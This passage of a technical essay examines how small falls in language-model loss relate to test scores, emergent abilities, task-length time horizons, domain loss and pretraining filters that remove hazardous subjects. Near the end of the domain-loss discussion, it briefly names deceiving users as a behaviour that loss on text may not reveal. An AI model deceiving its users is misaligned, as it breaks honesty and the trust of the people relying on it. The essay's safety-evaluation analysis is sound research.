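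### Noise in test scores

A model's test score can change even when its ability hasn't. If the model rates the correct continuation as only slightly more probable than a wrong one, a tiny change in its parameters can reverse the order. The model then gets the question wrong and drops a full point, although its loss on the correct answer has barely changed.

Bhagia and colleagues measured the noise by calculating how much the results varied across the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model. The table compares this variation with the effect of the running example, a fall of 0.0036 bits per byte in task loss, at that model's point on each curve.

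| Test | Questions | Expected gain in accuracy | Noise in accuracy | Noise in task loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.84 points | 0.16 points | 0.0007 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.15 points | 0.10 points | 0.0026 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 0.29 points | 0.32 points | 0.0024 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 0.20 points | 0.95 points | 0.0047 |

On HellaSwag, the improvement is five times the noise in both accuracy and loss. On OpenBookQA, the expected gain is one question out of 500, about a fifth of the noise in accuracy. The fall in task loss is about four fifths of the noise in task loss, so it is still hard to detect, but easier than the gain in accuracy. On MMLU, neither measure has an advantage. Bits per byte on correct answers is often the steadier measure, especially on small tests.

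Bhagia and colleagues report that tests with noisier task losses also had larger errors in the second step, with a correlation of 0.82 for the 7B model. The correlation falls to about 0.3 without Winogrande, which had both the noisiest loss and by far the largest error. Noise in the small models therefore suggests that a test may be hard to predict, but a test with little noise can still be hard to predict.

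Noise also complicates claims that models with equal loss differ in ability. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* compares ordinary training with DiLoCo, a method in which several copies of a model train separately for a while and then combine their changes. With ordinary training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 3.137 nats and scored 40.5 percent on HellaSwag. With DiLoCo and the same data, it reached 3.139 nats and scored 42.7 percent. DiLoCo also had higher accuracy in the other comparisons. However, the DiLoCo figures are the best of four configurations, chosen separately for each measure, so the loss and the accuracy may come from different runs. Picking the best of several noisy scores also makes a method look better than it is.

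Two ordinary runs from the same experiment avoid that problem. One had a loss of 3.091 and scored 40.7 percent on HellaSwag, while the other had a higher loss, 3.122, but scored 43.2 percent. The first run also had a slightly lower loss on the correct HellaSwag answers, 0.898 bits per byte compared with 0.904, despite its lower accuracy. So the mismatch arose in the second step, between the probability of the right answer and the choice among four. We can't tell from single runs whether the second model was better at choosing or was lucky on questions where the answers were nearly tied.

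The loss on correct answers can also show progress when accuracy is still near zero, which is why Qin and colleagues used it for programming problems that their small models could not solve. But it measures how well a model predicts one particular answer. A model's loss on a reference program can fall because the model has learned how programmers usually name variables, even though the programs it writes still fail to run. The loss can also fail to show progress if a model learns to solve the problem in a way that the reference answer doesn't use.

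## Can a small fall in loss bring a sudden new ability?

If scores rise gradually, evaluators get some warning from each model of what the next one will do. They worry more about an ability that one model lacks and its successor has, even though the loss fell by only a few hundredths. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls such abilities emergent, meaning that larger models have them and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

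People who report a sudden new ability may mean that a model's test score jumped, that its skill jumped, or that it became useful for a job it couldn't do before. Each of these can happen without the others. Jumps in scores are common and easy to produce, jumps in skill are much harder to establish, and jumps in usefulness depend on the job as well as the model.

### All-or-nothing scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that sudden jumps in ability come from the way researchers score tests. Many tests give a point only if the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is then that probability raised to the tenth power.

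| Chance of getting a token right | Loss on the answer (nats per token) | Wrong tokens per answer | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.51 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 59.9% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50 to 70 percent adds less than 3 points to the score, while raising it from 70 to 90 percent adds 32. On a test with 100 questions, the weakest model would usually score zero. The ability therefore seems to appear suddenly in a plot of the score, even though the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, by two at each step.

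If this explains the jumps, they should disappear when researchers give partial credit or collect enough answers to measure very low success rates. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed collecting more answers in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. Researchers need several thousand attempts to distinguish a model that succeeds once in a thousand from one that never succeeds.

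Partial credit makes progress easier to predict, but it isn't always the right measure of what a model can do. For example, a ten-character password with nine correct characters still fails. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is therefore much more relevant to whether evaluators could have predicted an ability than to whether the ability matters once a model has it.

### Four tasks that stayed at chance

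Model size is also a poor guide to when an ability appears. LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU exam questions because its developers had trained it on more and better-filtered text. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares scores with loss instead of model size.

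Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch, all with the same data, tokenizer and basic design. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers tested these three about every 43 billion tokens. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. The researchers used 12 tests, six in English and six similar ones in Chinese, covering factual questions, everyday scenes, reading comprehension, pronouns, exam questions and mathematical word problems.

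When the researchers plotted score against loss, models of all sizes fell on a single curve on every test. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly scored alike if their losses were equal. When the researchers plotted score against training compute instead, most tests showed different curves for different model sizes.

On eight tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the GSM8K word problems and a Chinese translation of those problems. On these, all three main models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, and then improved. The 28 models with shorter training runs stayed close to chance on all four. Three tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests on which Wei and colleagues had reported emergence, also had visible turning points.

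Du and colleagues propose a new definition on this basis: an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. They write the score above chance as:

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here L is the loss, η is the threshold and f rises as the loss falls. In the data, scores climb gradually once the loss is below the threshold. A model whose loss fell from 2.205 to 2.195 would cross the threshold but still score barely better than chance on MMLU. That fall of 0.01 nats matters for prediction, because results from above the threshold can't be used to predict results below it. An evaluator could test twenty models with losses between 2.2 and 3, find that all of them scored 25 percent on MMLU, and learn nothing about how fast the score would rise below the threshold.

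### Does the threshold survive a smoother score?

Du and colleagues checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the flat stretch. For MMLU and C-Eval, they replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can rise by any amount. This probability also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold.

They then tried the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had also used. It is the sum, over all the options, of the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. This score improved before the loss reached the threshold, which seems to support Schaeffer and colleagues. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. With four options, always answering A with certainty gives an average of 1.5, while giving every option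 25 percent gives 0.75. Above the threshold, the models scored no better than 0.75.

The loss on the correct answer has a similar problem. Xia and colleagues found in 2023 that this loss falls smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. Du and colleagues reply that the loss on wrong answers also falls, which doesn't help a model choose the correct one, and that the two losses diverge only late in training.

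This is good evidence that the flat stretch on the two exams isn't an artefact of counting right answers. Du and colleagues report no continuous measure for the word problems, so the evidence doesn't cover those. A solution to a word problem takes many tokens and earns a point only if the final number is right, so Schaeffer and colleagues' arithmetic could explain the flat stretch there.

The question format may also contribute to the threshold on the exams. Bhagia and colleagues scored MMLU by the model's loss on the text of each answer, and their model with 1.3 billion parameters was already on the rising part of the curve. Perhaps models learn some of the answers before they learn to match them to the exam's options. But Du and colleagues point out that scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. They think MMLU is simply harder. The two groups used different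 training data, so their results don't settle whether the format matters.

### Why 2.2 is not a universal number

The loss of 2.2 at which models gained these abilities is specific to one experiment. Du and colleagues measured loss on their own training mixture, four parts English to one part Chinese, using a tokenizer with a 65,000-token vocabulary. If the tokens were a tenth longer, equally good predictions would give a loss of 2.42 nats. A mixture with more code would lower the average loss without making the model better at law exams.

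Du and colleagues suggest measuring every model's loss on the same public text and correcting for vocabulary size. That would remove part of the problem, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on different data can still score differently at the same loss.

Du and colleagues also couldn't confirm the threshold in other developers' models. Results from the LLaMA and Pythia families supported the finding that size doesn't matter once loss is equal. However, the largest Pythia model never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and nobody outside Meta had LLaMA's intermediate checkpoints. Du and colleagues warn that larger models may bring no new thresholds. Evaluators can conclude from this work that thresholds exist, but they can't use it to predict where the next one is.

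### Parts of a skill that arrive at different times

A model may learn the parts of a task at different times and succeed only once it has learned them all. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, observed this in a transformer with 2.4 million parameters. They trained it on sequences of numerical values, where each sequence followed its own fixed rule. They cut the sequences into pieces, labelled each piece by its sequence, and mixed the pieces together.

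When an earlier sequence resumed, the model had to predict its next values. Only the label identified the sequence for the first value, but from the second value onwards the model could also use the value it had just seen. The model learned early in training to continue a sequence once it had resumed, but learned to use the label only well into training. Daniels and colleagues traced the two abilities to separate circuits in the network. They measured error as squared distance from the true value, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have caused the late improvement.

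Daniels and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested checkpoints from the Allen Institute's OLMo family on a translation task. The models could continue a translation before they could reliably start one.

If a test of a task like this required a complete answer, the model would score zero until it learned how to begin. Its score would then jump, because it could already do the rest. Both sides of the dispute would be partly right, because the model did learn one component of the skill late, and the scoring hid the components it had learned earlier. But the toy model is tiny, and one translation task is not enough to tell how often large models learn this way.

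Du and colleagues also suggest that a model may master one pattern in its data, such as addition, while still predicting the rest of the text poorly. If the pattern is rare, the average loss hardly changes when the model learns it.

### Small errors over long tasks

Abilities can also appear quickly without any threshold in the underlying skill, if a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a task of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. Setting this to one half gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

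n = ln 2 / (−ln p)

The denominator is the surprisal of a successful step. If each step depended on a single token, the denominator would be the model's loss on that token.

| Success per step | −ln p (nats) | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.020 | 34 | 11 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 0.005 | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 693 | 223 |

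Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.5 percent would look negligible on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the model can complete. On a 500-step task, the success rate rises from 0.7 percent at 99 percent per-step accuracy to 8 percent at 99.5 and 61 percent at 99.9.

Suppose the loss on every decisive token fell by the running example's full 0.01 nats. If it fell from 0.05 to 0.04, the task length would grow from 14 steps to 17. If it fell from 0.02 to 0.01, the length would double, and if it fell from 0.011 to 0.001, the length would grow elevenfold. Small improvements in loss therefore matter most for steps that the model already gets right nearly every time. However, the loss on decisive tokens can't be determined from the average loss.

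The formula also assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail, but a model that corrects its mistakes can complete much longer tasks with the same accuracy on single steps. If a model makes an error in 1 percent of steps but corrects 90 percent of its errors, only 0.1 percent of steps contain an error that makes the task fail, so it completes 693 steps half the time instead of 69. Correcting 95 percent would double that length.

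Mistakes can also cause further mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how long models could carry out a plan already written for them. A model received a dictionary that gave each word a number. At every turn it had to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single turn.

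However, accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Models made more mistakes when the preceding text contained their own earlier mistakes. Increasing the model's size didn't fix this, but letting the model reason before it answered helped. Because accuracy falls, the formula overstates how long a task the model can finish. The task was also deliberately simple and left little room for models to check and correct their work, as people do in real work.

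### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures task length directly. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays experts to do them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against human time and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Models usually finish much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

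| Model | Date of result | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) and others | November 2026 | about a working week |

METR changed its set of tasks during this period, so the rows are not exactly comparable. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. This fits the way errors compound over a task, since a model that makes fewer fatal errors can complete longer tasks.

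Independent errors don't fully explain the horizon, though. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR reports that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success, only one task in 64 would show six successes. Much of the failure must therefore come from particular tasks that the model can't do. Repeated attempts or slightly fewer random slips won't help with those tasks, and the horizon grows when the model learns something it lacked.

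The latest figures are also the least certain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The lower end is barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, so the apparent jump from 5 to 12 hours could be much smaller or much larger. Long tasks are scarce, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. By May 2026, METR considered any estimate above 16 hours unreliable.

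*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth in a year. Most of the figures for how long the new tasks take humans are still estimates.

The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger experts, which the reanalysis did not test.

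Equal multiples of time don't represent equal gains in skill, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. A small gain in skill could therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a factor of ten, required a much larger gain. The first increase would look like a sudden leap on METR's chart.

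Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. If so, whether a skill "jumps" depends partly on the chosen scale. Evaluators can still ask whether they could have predicted the skill in time from earlier models' results, which doesn't require equal units.

No published curve links time horizons to loss. METR tests models after post-training and with software tools, and most leading developers don't publish the losses that such a curve would need. So nobody can say how many minutes or hours a fall of 0.01 nats would add to a model's time horizon. The compounding formula shows that the effect could be large, but finding out would require measuring a series of models with known losses.

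### When a better score makes a model useful

A longer horizon on METR's tasks doesn't necessarily make a model useful for a particular job. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR found that models do worse on messier work. According to Faisal, models in the November update had to design evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff judged none of them good enough. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

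The results also vary within a single profession. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's coding agents affect AI research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents working without help completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

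Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such internal results with horizons inferred from benchmarks. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The exact ratios deserve little weight because Naam extrapolated the benchmark-based horizons from a general index of test scores instead of using METR's measurements of the same models. Still, METR's own findings about messy work would lead us to expect the benchmark-based horizons to be longer.

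A model can cross a sharp threshold of usefulness even when its skill and scores improve gradually. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking a model's attempt takes half an hour. If the attempt fails, the person still has to do the whole task. Using the model therefore saves time on average only if it succeeds more than one time in six. For a task of 200 independent steps, that requires 99.1 percent accuracy per step. The user loses an average of six minutes per task at 99.0 percent accuracy and saves six at 99.2 percent.

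Each user gains little just past the threshold, but people who need a similar amount of time to check an attempt all have a reason to start using the model at about the same time. Someone who can check an attempt in one minute would have a reason to start much earlier, when the model succeeds only once in 180 attempts. The same model can therefore become useful to different people at very different success rates, depending on how much time they lose on a failed attempt.

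## Can a small average difference hide a large change in one dangerous skill?

The average loss gives every token the same weight, whether it is a comma or the one step in a procedure that most people get wrong. Suppose a skill affects only one token in 100,000, and the probability of the right token there rises from 0.001 in the old model to 0.9 in a new one, so that a step the old model almost never got right is now usually right. The loss on that token falls by ln 900, or 6.8 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.00007 nats.

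That is about a third of 0.0002 nats, the smallest variation between training runs reported above, so nobody could detect it in the average loss. The fall of 0.01 nats in the running example could come from about 150 skills that each have an effect this small.

The near-ties that make test scores noisy can also determine whether a model gets a step within a response right. A model that always writes its most probable token will always fail at a step where the right token has probability 0.30 and a wrong one has 0.31. Raising the right token to 0.32 makes the model always succeed at that step, although the loss on the token falls by only 0.06 nats. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, point out that cross-entropy ignores how the right token ranks against the others.

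Most of the loss training removes has little to do with hard skills. A model that gives 50,000 tokens equal probability has a loss of ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats, so training it to a loss of 2.00 nats removes 8.8. *Dmitry's Koan*, an essay on interpretability, says that simple statistics about sequences of up to three or four words account for almost all of this reduction, even in a model with 80 billion parameters. But a program that predicts text from those statistics alone has a higher loss than GPT-1, OpenAI's first and very limited language model. The essay offers this as a rough illustration, without measurements. If "almost all" means 90 percent, the other 0.9 nats comes from everything else the large model has learned, including facts, programming and reasoning. A fall of 0.01 nats is about 0.1 percent of the whole reduction but about 1 percent of that remainder.

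### What a small KL divergence rules out

If the KL divergence between two models is small, there is a limit to how differently they can behave. Take any behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't show, such as containing a working program. Pinsker's inequality says that, when KL is the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses:

change in the behaviour's probability ≤ √(KL/2)

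Sorting all possible responses into those that show the behaviour and those that don't cannot raise the divergence between the two models, because it discards information. If the models show the behaviour with probabilities p and q, the divergence after sorting is at least 2(p − q)². A divergence of 0.02 nats per response therefore allows the probability of the behaviour to change by at most 10 percentage points.

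This limit is nearly exact for a behaviour that had about a 50% chance of occurring. If the behaviour was rare, a change of a few percentage points can be very large relative to its original probability. The table gives the smallest divergence of the new model from the old that permits each change.

| Probability before | Probability after | Times as frequent | Smallest KL (nats per response) |
|---|---|---|---|
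| 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 0.020 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 0.014 |
| One in a million | One in a thousand | 1,000 | 0.006 |
| One in a million | One in ten thousand | 100 | 0.0004 |

Raising a behaviour's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand takes less than a third of the divergence needed for a rise from 50 to 60 percent. A divergence of 0.02 nats could make a one-in-a-million behaviour as common as one in 350. For someone who can make 1,000 attempts and recognise a success, the increase to one in a thousand raises the chance of at least one success from 0.1 percent to 63 percent. The coverage profile is meant to show changes like this, which averages hide.

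Pinsker's inequality is also hard to apply because it needs the divergence between the two models, which a loss gap doesn't provide. To stay within 0.02 nats over a 500-token response, the models may diverge by only 0.00004 nats per token. Pythia models that differ only in their random seed diverge by about 0.28. Once the divergence reaches 2 nats per response, the inequality limits the change to 100 percentage points, which rules nothing out. The inequality is therefore useful for comparing a model with a lightly adjusted copy of itself, but not for comparing two separately trained models.

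The average divergence also depends on which prompts it covers. Suppose it is 0.02 nats over all user requests, and one request in 10,000 concerns a dangerous subject. The models could behave identically on everything else and diverge by an average of 200 nats on the dangerous requests. An evaluator who wants a guarantee about those requests has to measure the divergence on them.

### Loss on text about one subject

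The same remedy works for loss. If the decisive token from the first example comes up once per 100 tokens of specialist writing, the loss on that writing falls by 0.07 nats, which is easy to detect. Anthropic has applied this idea with datasets weighted by risk. Measuring this domain loss requires only a collection of text and the model's probabilities, so it takes far less work than building a new test of ability.

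A model's loss on one subject can rise a lot while its loss on other text barely changes. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on educational web pages after removing the most medical fifth of the text. Compared with a model trained on all the text, its loss was 0.02 nats lower on the remaining kinds of text but 1.27 nats higher on the correct answers to medical questions. It was 0.44 nats higher on biology questions and only 0.03 higher on exam questions from a wide range of subjects. Someone who checked only the non-medical text would have judged the filtered model slightly better. Even an average that includes a subject will barely show such a change if the subject makes up only a small share of the text.

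### Removing a subject from the training data

Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model comes from research on keeping dangerous knowledge out of models. Researchers use a classifier to find text on a subject, remove it before pretraining, and compare the resulting model with one trained on everything. Because they know which data the two models shared, they can see what can be learned from the loss on each subject. Most of these experiments use medicine or biology as a harmless stand-in, since small models can't do the tasks that worry people.

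In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7 percent of the tokens. A weak filter removed only those articles, while a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. A third method kept the biology articles but let them update only a small set of parameters, which the researchers set to zero after training. They then converted each loss into the training compute an ordinary model would need to reach it, which the table shows as a share of the full run.

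| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Culture, geography, history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | about 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | about 5% | 33% | 115% |
| Separate parameters | 1% | 62% | 95% |

Both filtered models did better than the ordinary one on culture, geography and history, because text on other subjects replaced the filtered biology in their training. The model with the weak filter predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with one twentieth of the compute, but it predicted general text as well as one trained with 10% more compute.

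Rathi and Radford (2026), *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a much larger effect when they filtered medicine out of the training data for models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed whole documents, the largest model's loss on medical papers was what an unfiltered model would reach with about a thirtieth of the compute. Hiding individual medical words and phrases wherever they occurred reduced that fraction to less than 1/7,000. A document filter misses many of these words and phrases because they often appear in documents that are mainly about something else.

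The factor of 7,000 is uncertain. If the amount of text grows in proportion to model size, the largest model used only about 900 times the compute of the smallest, so the figure appears to rest on extending the loss curve below the smallest model Rathi and Radford trained. They also acknowledge that loss is a somewhat unfair measure here, because token filtering directly stops the model from learning to predict medical words. They therefore tested the largest models on questions as well. With either kind of filtering, scores on two medical exams were close to chance, so the drop in medical skill is real. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

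Dangerous subjects are usually much rarer than medicine or biology. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens (about 0.25 percent of the data) from each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. They report a "compute ratio", the share of an unfiltered model's training run needed to reach the same loss as the model being tested. For models trained without some of these subjects, the ratio on general text was 0.99.

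In a larger series of models, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the bigger the filtered models were, the further they fell behind on the missing subjects. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which they can learn from other text, while larger models get more of their improvement from learning the subject itself. If that is right, multiplying compute by a given factor adds more specialist knowledge to frontier models than it did to small ones.

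Ability can rise even as the compute ratio falls. Roland and colleagues caution that the larger filtered models were still better at the missing subjects than the smaller ones. The ratio compares each filtered model with an unfiltered model of the same size, but whether a model can help with a dangerous task depends on its absolute ability.

Two experiments targeted hazardous knowledge more directly. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed text related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant drop in prose, code or general exam questions. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the model lost a third of its lead over guessing, but that lead was only 8.7 points. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper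 and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents that contained terms linked to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, with no observed harm to unrelated abilities, and took less than 1 percent of the training compute. Neither team expressed the lost skill as a multiple of compute.

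These researchers all changed one subject on purpose, but in ordinary development a model is unlikely to gain a single dangerous skill and nothing else. Shilov and colleagues' weak filter left medicine and chemistry articles in place, yet the model still got worse at predicting them, because knowledge of biology helps with both. A model that improves at virology through larger scale or a better design will probably improve at related subjects too. A large isolated gain is more likely when a developer has added new data on the subject, so an evaluator should check both what changed in the training text and how far the loss fell.

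### What domain loss leaves out

A fall in domain loss may reflect style more than knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned their filtered model on medical papers, and it matched the unfiltered model's loss on such papers after only 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. That is too little text to teach a model medicine. A likely explanation is that fine-tuning taught the filtered model the layout and phrasing of medical papers, which neither model had learned well from training on web pages. This would have lowered its loss enough to offset the medical knowledge it still lacked.

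Other results fit this explanation. Shilov and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of text, Wikipedia articles, and their weakly filtered model needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up. O'Brien and colleagues, who tested knowledge with questions, found that their filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens. But the three experiments also differed in subject, model size and fine-tuning method, so style may not explain the whole difference.

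An evaluator can partly correct for style by also measuring loss on similar writing about a harmless subject. Roland and colleagues similarly put ordinary scientific papers into their general training data, processed the same way as the papers on sensitive subjects. If a new model's loss falls by 0.03 nats on both virology and geology papers, the model has probably become better at predicting scientific papers in general. If the loss falls by 0.10 nats on virology and 0.03 on geology, the evaluator has reason to test the model's knowledge of virology.

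Domain loss is still an average, so it can also hide a large change on a few decisive tokens. Shilov and colleagues checked for this by plotting the loss on each token of their biology articles, and found that removing biology had raised the loss moderately on many tokens. When Roland and colleagues removed a subject from a model, the increase was concentrated in a small set of specialist tokens. The methods and datasets differ, so it isn't clear which pattern is more common. Looking at the distribution of changes as well as their average takes little extra work.

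The test text may also have leaked into the training data. *Dmitry's Koan* gives the example of a quotation that fans share online a few dozen times, so copies end up in both the training and test text. A model that memorises the quotation gets a lower test loss without learning anything of wider use. Well-known scientific results spread in the same way. Testing on text written after the developer collected the training data avoids most of this problem, though new papers often repeat old passages.

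Choosing the test text means judging which text is dangerous, and a classifier can get that wrong. In the Anthropic experiment, the classifier that did best on artificial examples did poorly on real training documents. When the researchers added it as a second stage, the filtered model scored slightly higher on the hazard test than the unfiltered one. Glarou and Jaggi note that they used the same classifier to filter their training data and to sort some of their test text, so both could contain the same errors. A model could learn a relevant fact from a document that the classifier missed, while the test text contained nothing similar.

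A model's loss on text about a subject mostly measures knowledge, even if the text is perfectly chosen. Someone carrying out a long technical project also has to plan the work, notice when a step has failed and find out why. Published papers describe the procedure that worked and usually leave out the failures. If those failures are what stops most people, a model could get much better at predicting the papers without becoming more helpful. A model could also become far more useful by getting better at planning and troubleshooting in general, while its loss on the papers hardly changes.

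Rathi and Radford recognise a similar limit in their own filter, which looks for text about medicine although the aim is to remove medical ability. Some of the text that builds an ability may not mention the subject. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a filter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Domain loss is probably also more informative about how much virology a model knows than about a behaviour, such as deceiving its users, that has no literature of its own.

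A high domain loss doesn't prove that a model is safe, either. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use hazard-related information when it was supplied in the prompt, as a search tool might do. Loss on an isolated passage measures how well a model predicts the text from memory, so it doesn't show what the model could do for a user who supplies the right documents.

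## Does loss still track capability after post-training and with more thinking time?

Search tools, better prompts and more time to reason make a model more useful without changing its parameters, so its loss stays the same. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the parameters, but they train the model to do something other than predict ordinary text. A model that has learned to answer every question helpfully may get worse at predicting text from an internet forum, where many questions get a joke or no reply. Its loss on web text would then rise even as it became more useful.

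Pretraining loss describes the base model, which is the model at the end of the text-prediction stage. But people use and misuse the system that developers build from it. Whether a 0.01-nat drop in the base model's loss still matters depends on how much the later stages add to its capability and whether they add the same amount to every base model.

### Post-training gains in units of compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared a wide range of post-training methods on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain. For each method, they took the test score of a model trained with compute C with the method added, then estimated the training compute C′ needed to reach the same score without it. The gain is the ratio C′/C.

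They relied entirely on other papers' experiments, looking for cases where a small model with the method beat a larger model without it. Each case gives a lower bound on the gain. One is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, which beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests is equivalent to at least 20 times the training compute. The tools did not significantly improve translation.

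| Method | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Language understanding | over 26 | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Many | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| Toolformer | Facts, arithmetic, dates | over 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | Mathematical word problems | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
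| LATS, a program that runs the model as an agent | Programming | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
| InstructGPT, trained on human preferences | Following instructions | over 3,900 | 0.3% | unchanged |

Most of the methods improved performance as much as using more than 5 times the training compute would, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training. The running example's fall of 0.01 nats was equivalent to using 1.4 or 4.3 times the compute. On a task that suits it, one low-compute method from 2023 could therefore improve a model more than moving to its successor would.

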